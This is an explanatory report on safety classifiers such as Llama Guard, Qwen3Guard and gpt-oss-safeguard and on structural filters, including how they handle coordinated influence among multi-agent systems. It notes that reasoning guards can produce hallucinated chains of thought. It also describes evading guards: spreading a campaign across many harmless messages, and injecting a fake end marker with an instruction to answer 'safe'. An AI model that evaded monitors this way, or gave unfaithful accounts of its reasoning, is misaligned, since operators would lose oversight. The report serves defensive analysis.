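# Llama Guard and similar safety classifiers, and their limits against coordinated influence

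## What guard classifiers, structural filters and coordinated influence are

A guard classifier, or guard for short, is a language model that reads text entering or leaving an AI system and labels it safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta released its first Llama Guard model in December 2023 and published the weights, so anyone can run it. Developers place guards around chatbots and also around multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents exchange messages and affect each other's decisions. In these systems, many messages at once can influence a group, even if none is objectionable alone. Structural filters are defences that examine the pattern of traffic or the declared outline of a plan, rather than the meaning of the text.

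Suppose a company lets an agent choose its next supplier of data storage, and the agent takes advice from other agents. Within one minute, twenty agents set up by the same person write to it. Each message is polite, gives a true fact (Supplier B had no outage last year, Supplier B answers support calls within the hour), and recommends Supplier B. A guard that reads the messages one at a time finds nothing unsafe, which is correct under its policy. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for the family's fourth generation, lists fourteen hazard categories. Defamation covers false statements that injure a living person, and the elections category covers incorrect information about voting. No category covers a large number of true statements in favour of the same purchase. A rule that counted how many messages reach one agent per minute would react well before the twentieth, and it would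 not need a model to read them.

### Where a guard sits and what a flag does

An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. If it blocks an unsafe request, the operator also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the main model's answer. It can catch cases the input guard can't, since an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful result, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. Meta adds that the main model may answer an unsafe prompt safely, so waiting for the output can avoid an unnecessary block. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first model in the family, treats checking prompts and checking answers as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and agents mostly supply them.

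The third position is between agents, where a developer has to add a guard deliberately. According to *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final output. In a chain of five agents, those checks don't cover messages among the inner agents, so the twenty messages about Supplier B might never reach a guard. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) recommends a separate safety agent that reviews, cleans or flags the messages agents send each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) puts a filter at every agent's boundary to process each incoming and outgoing message.

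Even a guard in the right place usually classifies one exchange at a time. Llama Guard can take several turns of a conversation as input, which gives it some context, but if twenty senders each open a conversation, it classifies each one separately.

The guard only issues a label, and the developer decides what to do with it. The bluntest response is to stop everything, as OpenAI's toolkit does by raising an error when the final output is flagged. A check on a tool call (a request by the agent to run an outside program) can instead reject that one call with a message. The developer can also have the system pause before a sensitive action until a person approves it. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Oracle, uses four outcomes: allow the event, return feedback so that the agent can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block the event. If checks disagree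 about an event, the most restrictive outcome applies.

### Structural filters

A structural filter bases its decisions on who sends what to whom, when, how often or how strongly, or on the declared fields of a plan. It does not use the meaning of the text.

The simplest structural filter is a cap on messages per sender, say five an hour, which stops one noisy agent from flooding the others. It does nothing against the twenty messages about Supplier B, because each sender wrote only once. To stop those, the operator would need to limit how many messages a single recipient gets per minute. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes a more elaborate filter that combines a map of the permitted message flows among agents with a detector that flags anomalies such as unexpected recipients and unusual volumes.

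A filter can also keep every message but change how much each one counts. An agent that pools advice might give a known colleague a weight of 1 and an unknown sender a weight of 0.2, so twenty strangers would carry as much weight as four colleagues. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) mentions frameworks that keep re-evaluating the reliability of each participating agent. That is a sensible basis for the weights, though a patient attacker could presumably earn a high weight by behaving well for a while.

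The third example applies to systems that write a plan before they write a message. Such a plan, called an influence policy in the simulation studies, has fixed fields for the message's targets, theme, intensity, timing and type of claim. A filter can then refuse any plan whose claim type is "misleading" or whose intensity exceeds a ceiling, before the message is written. *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) uses rules of this sort. They take very little computation, since a program only compares a few values, but they depend entirely on accurate labels. If a plan's claims are labeled factual but the resulting message is misleading, a rule on claim type won't block it.

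Guards and structural filters can work together. The framework from Kachuee and colleagues combines model-based checks of content with fixed checks of routes and message formats, so it can block any direct message from a database agent to an email service, whatever the message contains.

### Coordinated influence and its neighbours

Coordinated influence is an effort by several senders, or by one planner using many messages, to move a group's beliefs or choices. The common aim makes it coordinated, even if the messages don't resemble each other. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines coordination as action around a shared campaign objective, even where individual messages or personas appear independent, and adds that a large volume of AI-generated political content is not by itself a swarm. The definition in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025)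 describes agents that pursue a shared objective while varying tone and content. Coordination doesn't require a commander either. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), a study of simulated influence campaigns, covers arrangements ranging from agents that share only a goal to agents that decide on tactics together.

Coordinated influence is harder for a moderator to remove than a single harmful message. A message that gives a false polling date is harmful even if one account sends it once, and deleting it removes the harm. Deleting any one of the twenty messages about Supplier B leaves nineteen, with much the same effect. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* that each message looks organic and the influence is visible only in the aggregate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based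 AI Agents* (2026) locates such failures in the interaction graph (the network of who exchanges messages with whom) rather than in any individual agent.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. The instructions may be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in material the model fetches, such as a web page or a database record (indirect injection). The attack works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel of text. In the supplier case, the receiving agent weighs advice as it is meant to, without any injected instructions, but somebody has arranged for that advice to favor one side. The two attacks can be combined, since an injected instruction could make honest agents join a campaign.

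Coordinated influence is hardest to distinguish from honest agreement. If the power fails in a building, twenty monitoring agents may report it within the same minute, and their traffic looks just like that of the twenty senders who favour Supplier B. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) uses the term organic synchronization for users who converge on similar behaviour without arranging it, and contrasts it with astroturfing, the fabrication of grassroots support. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) distinguishes between coordination, inauthenticity and harmfulness. A person who runs one fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. Volunteers who post for a charity at an agreed hour are coordinating, but their posts are neither fake nor harmful. Data on timing and volume are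 evidence of coordination but give little evidence of inauthenticity or harm, so a structural filter will also raise false alarms, though in different cases from a guard classifier.

### Measures, and why most flags can be wrong

Recall is the share of harmful items that a guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, so it depends on both of these rates and on how common harmful items are.

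Take 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All messages | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The guard catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only 90 of its 2,088 flags are correct, a precision of about 4%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or about one false alarm per 1,100 harmless messages.

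The same guard looks excellent on a test set with a larger share of harmful prompts. XSTest, one of the sets Artificial Analysis uses, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. With the same two rates, the guard would correctly flag 180 prompts and wrongly flag 5, a precision of 97%. Readers therefore can't infer much about a guard's performance on live traffic from its precision or F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) unless they also know how much of that traffic is harmful. Operators can usually trade one error for the other by making the guard stricter or more lenient, and the right choice depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm in their product.

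All these figures are based on individual items, which seriously limits their use for measuring defences against coordinated influence. Each of the twenty messages about Supplier B is harmless under the policy, so a guard that passes them all has no misses and no false alarms, even if the campaign succeeds. Attack success rate is the share of whole attacks that achieve their aim despite the defence, so the supplier campaign, if it worked, would count as one success for the attacker. A filter that blocked every message would bring this rate to zero but make the system useless, so the rate needs to be paired with a measure of how well the system still does its job. Kachuee and colleagues therefore look for the lowest attack success rate among defences that let the agents do their ordinary tasks about as well as they would without protection.

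Studies that compare defences usually rank them on one outcome, the primary measure. A secondary risk measure covers a further risk that the study reports but the primary measure does not capture. The most important example here is burst timing, in which a sender delivers influence messages in a concentrated burst instead of at regular intervals. The margin is the difference between two defences on the same measure. If both defences stop everything that the primary measure covers, the margin there is zero, and only the secondary measures can separate them. Whether a margin on a secondary measure is worth having is a separate question, since a burst is a warning sign and does not itself injure anyone.

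### The claim under test

Guard classifiers and structural filters both stop openly misleading content. The structural filter does better on secondary risk measures such as burst timing.

The claim comes from de Curtò and colleagues, who compared their own filter with a stand-in for Llama Guard, not with Meta's model. Several kinds of evidence bear on it. Design documents show what a guard receives as input, and therefore what it cannot take into account. Benchmarks of single prompts and responses bear on the claim's first sentence, because they measure how much plainly harmful text a guard stops. Theory can settle whether better training could close the gap for a guard that reads one message at a time, or whether a single message lacks the information needed. The simulation tests both sentences directly, but under artificial conditions. Experiments with working teams of agents can measure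 the attack success rate against each kind of defence. Observation of live platforms matters most for the second sentence, which would matter much less in practice if real campaigns spread their messages over weeks.

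## How Llama Guard and its successors reach a verdict

Like any other language model, Llama Guard takes a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Inan and colleagues turned this into a classifier by writing the moderation task as a text whose natural next word is either "safe" or "unsafe". The guard can use only what is in that text and what it learned in training.

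### From prompt to verdict in the 2023 model

Llama Guard's prompt has four parts. The guidelines are a numbered list of harm categories, describing what is safe and unsafe under each. In Inan and colleagues' example, a category lists what a text "can" do, such as discuss the subject, and what it "should not" do, such as assist or encourage harm. An instruction specifies whether to check the user's messages or the agent's, and the same model does both with only a few words of the instruction changed. The third part is the conversation, which may be a single message or many turns. The remaining part sets the output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line gives the codes of the violated categories, each the letter O followed by a number.

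In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and an agent answers that he should go to the zoo and steal one. When the instruction is to check the user's message, the output is "safe", because a question about buying an animal violates none of the categories. When the instruction is to check the agent's answer, the output is "unsafe", followed on the second line by O3, the code for Criminal Planning in that prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a guide for developers who use the later versions, adds that a check on the user's message must leave out the agent's answer. A check on the answer must include the question, because without it, it isn't clear what the agent suggests stealing.

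The guard also yields a score. In the 2023 model's vocabulary "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the whole decision falls on the first token of the output, and a developer can read off its probability. Call the model's raw scores for the two words u (unsafe) and s (safe). If practically all the probability falls on these two words, then

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that u exceeds s by 0.94 for the agent's answer about the tiger. That gives a probability of 0.72. For the user's question, s exceeds u by 2.4, which gives 0.08. The developer picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

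| Threshold | User's question (0.08) | Agent's answer (0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | blocked | blocked |
| 0.5 | passed | blocked |
| 0.8 | passed | passed |

Meta reports using a threshold of 0.5 in the model card for Llama Guard 2. A developer who ignores the score and uses the guard's written verdict gets nearly the same result, since on ordinary settings the model writes whichever verdict is more likely. With the same guard and policy, a developer might choose a threshold of 0.05 for a children's homework helper and 0.8 for a forum for crime writers.

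A language model generates each token from the tokens before it, so the category codes, which come after the label, can't affect the label. The codes identify which rule the text broke, but the guard doesn't work through the rules in writing before it produces the label. To get a separate score for each category, Inan and colleagues ran the model once for each of the six categories, listing only that category in the prompt.

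### Training on 13,997 examples

Inan and colleagues started from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weak points) then labeled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. The researchers randomly split the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs 3:1, using about 10,500 for training and the rest for evaluation.

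The six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. Criminal planning, which included crimes that fit no other category, accounted for 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, and self-harm for 89. If a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any answer that doesn't point to health resources breaks the rules, even if it is supportive. "Unsafe" therefore means that a text breaks Meta's rules, which may not match another company's idea of harm.

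Meta built Llama Guard on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of three, mainly to keep running costs low. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors, roughly a single pass through the data. That is very little for a language model, but it was enough because Llama 2 had already learned from its original training what theft and weapons are. It had not learned the task, however, and when Inan and colleagues gave the unmodified Llama 2 the same kind of prompt, it produced only malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

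A guard that receives its rules as text also has to respond when that text changes. If the forum for crime writers deletes Criminal Planning from the list, the answer about the tiger should pass, but a model that had only learned to flag advice to steal would still flag it. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues altered the training data in two ways. In some examples, they removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label, so the tiger answer might appear without Sexual Content on the list and still be labeled unsafe. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to safe, so the tiger answer would appear without Criminal Planning on the list and be labeled safe.

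The same text can thus appear in training with both labels, and the model can get both right only if its output depends on the category list. If shortened lists always came with the label "safe", the model could learn that a short list means a safe text and ignore which categories were on it. Removing categories that the text did not violate prevents this, because some short lists then come with the label "unsafe". Inan and colleagues also shuffled the category numbers, so that O3 would not always stand for crime.

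Because of this training, the guard ought to pass a harmful text whenever no listed category covers the harm. The developer who writes the list therefore decides which harms the guard checks for.

### From six categories to fourteen

In Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, Meta replaced its own six categories with a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that was drawing up a common set of AI hazards for benchmarks. Meta switched because guards that learned different policies are hard to compare. Each tends to do best on test data that follow the policy it learned.

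Llama Guard 2 covered 11 of the 13 MLCommons categories. Meta explained that it left out elections and defamation because moderating them requires up-to-date facts and the ability to tell whether a statement is true. For these two categories, Meta recommended running another system alongside Llama Guard 2, such as one that retrieves documents and checks the statement against them.

Meta also extended the training on altered lists by having a larger model, Llama 2 70B, write different policy descriptions that would flip the correct labels of existing examples. For the tiger answer, such a description might forbid only crimes against people, so advice on stealing an animal would be labeled safe. Like the 2023 model, its successor was trained on lists in which categories were included or left out, but it was also trained on categories whose meaning changed. This further encouraged it to use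 the full description and not just the category's name.

Llama Guard 3, released in July 2024, added elections and defamation to the list of categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card for the main version, repeats the earlier concern in a milder form, saying that these categories and intellectual property may require current factual knowledge, and that products very sensitive to them should use more complex systems. The model is now instructed to flag false voting information, but Meta describes no new way for it to look up facts. It has to recognize falsehoods from what it learned in training, so it can't check a claim about a polling place that moved last week.

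Meta itself added the fourteenth category, Code Interpreter Abuse. A code interpreter lets a chatbot run programs, and an attacker can use it to overload the computer or break out of the restricted area in which the programs run. Llama Guard 3 also checks answers that a model builds from web search results. It supports eight languages (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai). To reduce false alarms, Meta also trained it on harmless prompts, in several languages, of a kind that chatbots tend to refuse.

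Two more versions followed in September 2024. One has 1 billion parameters and is small enough to run on phones. The other has 11 billion and accepts one image along with the text.

Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, combined text and images in one model of 12 billion parameters and can take several images at once. Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. In Scout's layers, a router sends each token to one of sixteen specialized sub-networks, and a shared sub-network processes every token. Meta deleted the router and the specialized sub-networks, kept the shared one, and trained the remaining model to classify content. The resulting model fits on a single graphics processor. About three quarters of the training data were text only. Meta tested the model mostly on prompts with a few images, most often three, and warns that performance may differ with many more.

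| | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025 |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion |
| Categories | 6 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Languages | English | English | 8 | 8 |
| Images | none | none | none | several |
| Tool use | no | no | search, code | code (text only) |

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 4 states that the guard does not support images made with generative AI. The guard also isn't designed for images without text. An influence campaign's AI-generated pictures would therefore fall outside the guard's intended use, although a developer could still run the guard on them.

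### Influence in the categories

Defamation and Elections are the categories closest to influence. Defamation requires a falsehood about a living person, and Elections requires one about how voting works. A false report that Supplier A loses its customers' data seems to fit neither definition, because it injures a company. A slanted account of a candidate's career in which every sentence is true also fits neither.

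Other categories cover some tactics that an influence campaign might use. Non-Violent Crimes includes fraud, scams, threats and intimidation, and Hate includes texts that demean people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. A guard could flag messages that used these tactics. But none of the four versions has a category for manipulation as such, deception in general, or pretending that many people hold a view.

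Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama Guard 3 prohibits using the model for disinformation, spam, fake reviews and other false online engagement. People accept this policy as part of the license when they download the model. Its rules aren't in the list of categories in the guard's prompt, so the guard doesn't apply them to the text it checks.

A developer can write the missing category. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* shows how to replace the default categories with custom ones, or leave some out, in a line or two of code. The standard prompt may give only a category's name, such as "Defamation", and the guard then relies on the meaning it learned in training. For a new category like manipulation, the developer would want to supply a full description and perhaps a few examples. Inan and colleagues found that adding two to four examples per category, including safe texts that resemble violations,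 helped the 2023 model adapt to another company's policy. A manipulation category written this way would probably help with a message that exaggerates or preys on fear. The messages about Supplier B are harder to describe, because no single message can be told apart from an honest recommendation.

### A third label, and verdicts on unfinished text

Alibaba's Qwen group developed its own guards, introduced in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), in response to two complaints about guards of this type. With only two labels, a guard gives borderline texts a verdict that suits some products and not others. A guard that needs the complete answer also can't intervene while a chatbot is still writing.

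The Qwen Team added the label "controversial" for borderline texts. The developer chooses whether to treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This works much like a threshold, but with two settings instead of a continuous scale. The guard also reports whether the chatbot refused the request, which helps an operator check whether the chatbot refuses too often.

People had labeled very few examples as controversial, so the Qwen Team used models to label more. The team had found that a guard trained on a larger share of safe examples becomes more lenient about borderline texts. It divided the training data into two halves and, on each half, trained a strict model and a lenient one with different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples. These models then labeled the other half, so that none of them labeled its own training data. The team labeled a text "controversial" when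 the strict and lenient models disagreed about it. The report is inconsistent about which mixture gives the stricter model, but the method doesn't depend on it. The team defines a controversial text as one whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application, but this method doesn't require that people disagree about the text.

Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages and dialects. It was trained on more than 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as the first Llama Guard. Some were pairs with similar wording and opposite labels, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a cake, so that the model wouldn't treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

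One of its nine categories, "Politically Sensitive Topics", comes closer to covering influence than anything in Meta's list. It applies to falsehoods that someone deliberately invents or spreads about public figures, history or government actions, if they are demonstrably untrue and could deceive the public or harm society. This scope is much broader than polling dates and personal reputations. But the category still requires a demonstrable falsehood, and it also requires intent, which a guard can hardly verify from the text of one message.

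The Qwen Team built a streaming version that can intervene while an answer is still being written. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic language models, describes this guard as issuing a verdict at every token, based on that token and all those before it. It has two classification heads, which are small output components attached to the language model. One gives the safety label and the other gives the harm category. In the answer about the tiger, the label would presumably stay at "safe" through the words about going to the zoo and change at the word "steal", before the user has the full sentence. Llama Guard could imitate this only by processing the text from the start each time it grew longer. The Qwen Team reports that the streaming version is modestly less accurate than the version that judges complete texts.

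Streaming lets a guard act earlier on one answer, but it doesn't connect that answer with anything written elsewhere. Twenty streaming guards on twenty conversations would share no more information with each other than twenty copies of Llama Guard.

### Guards that reason, and guards for one danger

Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first word it writes, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it gives a label. gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text and comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), developers can choose among three levels of reasoning effort and read the full chain of thought.

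gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer supplies with each request, rather than a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". A company could require agents that recommend a supplier to say who operates them, and the guard would apply the rule the same day, without new training data. If the twenty messages about Supplier B lacked this statement, the guard would have grounds to flag them all. It would also flag honest recommendations that lacked the statement, and the sender could get around the rule with a false statement.

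Readable reasoning helps an operator find a badly drafted rule, but it isn't a reliable record of how the guard arrived at its label. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the safety challenges OpenAI observed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples still do better than reasoning guards on complex tasks. Reasoning guards are more attractive where a company has few examples or changes its policy often.

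Other developers keep the older design and make it cheaper to adapt. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* of its NemoGuard content-safety model describes a guard that, like Llama Guard, gets its list of categories in the prompt. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes a multilingual guard trained with low-rank adaptation. In this technique, the developer leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices together contain 65,536 at the rank of 8 that NVIDIA used. A company with its own policy can train a correction of this size far more cheaply than a whole model.

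Some guards look for a single kind of danger. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 detects prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends the smaller version, with 22 million parameters, to developers who have little computing power and need only English, though its protection is slightly weaker. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also have a narrow focus, mainly jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that language models generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

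Llama Guard is itself a language model, and the text it checks may contain instructions addressed to it. Meta's prompt template marks the start and end of the conversation with ordinary text, so a message could in principle include a fake end marker followed by a fake instruction to answer "safe". Meta warns that such attacks may bypass Llama Guard 4 and refers developers to Prompt Guard 2, a separate detector whose one narrow task is to catch them, which reduces the weakness to some extent. A similar detector for coordinated influence would need data on many messages at once, which a classifier of single texts does not get.

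### Running cost

Llama Guard's output is short, just one word for a safe text, so most of the computation goes into processing the prompt. The delay is still noticeable. In one 2026 implementation, a call to Llama Guard 3 took between 782 and 1,387 milliseconds with the model already loaded into memory. A chatbot that checks both the user's message and its own answer would add this delay twice, about 1.6 to 2.8 seconds in total. Checking the twenty messages about Supplier B one after another would take 16 to 28 seconds, and checking a thousand messages between agents would take 13 to 23 minutes. These times depend on the hardware, and an operator can process several messages at once, but the delay gives developers an obvious incentive to leave out checks on messages between agents.

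Smaller guards need less computing power. Besides the 1-billion-parameter model, Meta offers a version of Llama Guard 3 8B that stores its weights less precisely, which makes the file about 40% smaller with little effect on accuracy in Meta's own tests. Reasoning guards need more computing power because they write out an argument before giving the label. TechInformed reports that computing needs and delay can rule out constant use of gpt-oss-safeguard. According to Maginative, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent OpenAI launches. One compromise is to run a small guard on everything and pass only the doubtful cases to a reasoning guard, but a polite recommendation that the small guard rates as clearly safe would never be passed on.

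### What the input contains and what it leaves out

A call to Llama Guard 3 contains a policy, the role to check and one conversation. Llama Guard 3 is instructed to assess only the last message in that role, with the earlier turns as context. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks about the color of an apple and then of the sky, and the guard has to assess only the answer about the sky. Some software sends less of the conversation, such as the Llama Guard 3 wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents, which sends one user prompt and, optionally, one response.

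The guard's input doesn't include other conversations, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a developer pasted all twenty messages about Supplier B into a single conversation, the input would include them all, but the guard's instruction would still be to assess the last one.

The template also identifies a speaker only as "User" or "Agent", with no place for a name, the age of an account, the person who operates an agent, or the sender's earlier messages. Twenty senders with one owner therefore get the same "User" label as a colleague with a ten-year record of good advice.

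The template has no field for time, so a recommendation that arrives alone produces the same prompt as an identically worded one that arrives in the same second as nineteen others. A guard of this design therefore cannot measure burst timing, the secondary risk measure in the claim under test, however accurately it classifies text.

The guard's input also omits network position, meaning who else received the message, which senders are in contact with each other, and how many agents rely on the recipient. The guard therefore gives a message the same score whether its recipient advises a hundred other agents or none, even though the message may do far more damage in the first case.

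The score depends only on the policy, the role and the conversation, so identical inputs get the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences. Newer designs mostly improve how the score is computed and keep the same kind of input. The version of Qwen3Guard for complete texts takes instructions, a policy and a dialogue, and its streaming version takes the beginning of one text. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer has much more freedom over the policy, but the evidence still has to be in the text under review.

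A developer could add the missing facts to that text, such as a note that nineteen other accounts sent similar advice within the last minute. It is hard to predict how Llama Guard would respond, because Meta describes training data made up of conversations, search results, code and images, and doesn't mention traffic records. A reasoning guard with a suitable policy might well make sensible use of such a note. However, the log of a busy network would not fit in the guard's input. Inan and colleagues trained their model on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and NVIDIA gives a limit of about 8,000 for its guard. Another program would first have to keep the log, group similar messages and count them, which is most of what a structural filter does.

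## Benchmark tests of guards on single prompts and responses

A benchmark for guards is a list of texts that people or other models have already labeled safe or unsafe. The tester gives the guard one item at a time and counts how many of its verdicts match the labels. Usually, no attacker watches which messages get through and tries again, and no other agent reads the text or acts on it. This makes the tests easy to run and repeat, and it lets testers compare two guards fairly on the same items.

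In a typical test, Artificial Analysis compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several of its own guards in the comparison. Each guard classified 7,232 prompts without chatbot answers: 5,083 from ToxicChat (real messages to a public chatbot demo), 1,699 from WildGuardTest (partly synthetic, partly written by people) and 450 from XSTest. Artificial Analysis then averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counted roughly eleven times as much as one from ToxicChat. It found no single best guard, since some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones.

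A guard's benchmark score depends on the labels, and each label is someone's interpretation of a policy. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) discuss a chatbot's answer explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The dataset labels the answer safe. Suleymanov and colleagues consider it unsafe because MLCommons' policy forbids false information presented as fact, but a guard that flagged it would be marked wrong. Errors like this are probably not common enough to change the rankings. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had two language models relabel 150 items from six benchmarks, and each agreed closely with the existing labels (kappas of 0.87 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

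### The first Llama Guard's scores in 2023

Inan and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the guard's threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect guard has an area of 1, while one that scores items at random has an area about equal to the share of harmful items in the test set.

Llama Guard was compared with two older services. OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into eleven categories of harm, and Google's Perspective rates comments for qualities such as toxicity, insults and threats.

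| | Llama Guard's test set, prompts | Llama Guard's test set, responses | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard led by a wide margin on test items that came from the same source as its training data and were labeled by the same red team under the same policy. OpenAI's service narrowly led on OpenAI's own set. Each company's classifier thus did best on data that followed that company's rules. Neither had this advantage on ToxicChat, where all three classifiers scored lowest.

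The fall from 0.945 to 0.626 matters because a developer's own traffic will differ from Meta's test set at least as much as ToxicChat does. One cause of the fall is that the datasets define harmful content differently. When Inan and colleagues put OpenAI's categories in the prompt, the score on OpenAI's test set rose only slightly, from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding a few examples per category raised it to 0.872, slightly above OpenAI's own service. Another cause is that people chatting with a public demo write differently from people trying to provoke a chatbot for research. Further training helped with both problems, and Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training data to match plain Llama 2 trained on all of it.

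A third cause is that unsafe prompts are rarer in ToxicChat. They make up about 7% of its test set, compared with about 48% of the prompts in Meta's dataset. A guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both datasets would have a precision of about 94% on Meta's and 58% on ToxicChat. Real traffic may well contain an even smaller share of unsafe prompts.

### Recall and false positives in 2025 and 2026

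Newer tests usually report recall and false positive rates directly. Hu tested four guards and several general language models on about 200 items, half harmful and half harmless, from each of seven benchmarks. Suleymanov and colleagues used chatbot responses from nine sources, mostly attacks, which three people had labeled under MLCommons' policy. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI, ShieldGemma from Google and Aegis from NVIDIA.

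| | Recall, Hu | False positive rate, Hu | Recall, Suleymanov and colleagues | False positive rate, Suleymanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | not tested | not tested | 78.8% | 16.6% |
| WildGuard | 89.1% | 13.1% | 94.2% | 15.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 49.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Aegis | 83.3% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
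| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | not tested | not tested | 90.1% | 6.9% |

Llama Guard 3 misses about a third of the harmful items in both tests, but its false positive rate is almost eight times as high in the second. This may be because many of the harmless items in that test are answers to attacks, so they come with suspicious requests. ShieldGemma's recall differs even more between the tests, perhaps partly because testers have to supply a guideline, so its score depends on the guideline as well as the model. Suleymanov and colleagues caution that gpt-oss-safeguard, which did well, was given a prompt that follows the same MLCommons policy as the labels.

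CourtGuard has one agent argue that a response is unsafe and another defend it, both citing policy documents, before a third gives the verdict. In a test run by its developers, it reached a recall of up to 95.7% with a false positive rate of about 11%. Across eight datasets, its best version had an average F1 of 0.86, against 0.84 for WildGuard, 0.78 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.75 for Llama Guard 4. All of them struggled on ToxicChat, where no system's F1 exceeded 0.58.

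Specialized training makes a large difference. When Hu had Llama-3.1-8B, a general chat model the same size as Llama Guard 3, moderate the same items, it flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Hu also found that several guards missed harmful items more often outside their stated coverage than within it. One of the seven benchmarks consists of immoral acts described without toxic language, and a guard with no rule against immorality in general will miss many of these even when it applies its policy correctly.

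*ExpGuard* (2026) shows most clearly how keeping the false positive rate low reduces recall. It reports recall in three specialized domains at fixed false positive rates. At a rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of harmful prompts and 48.1% of harmful responses. At 5%, it caught 50.6% and 65.1%.

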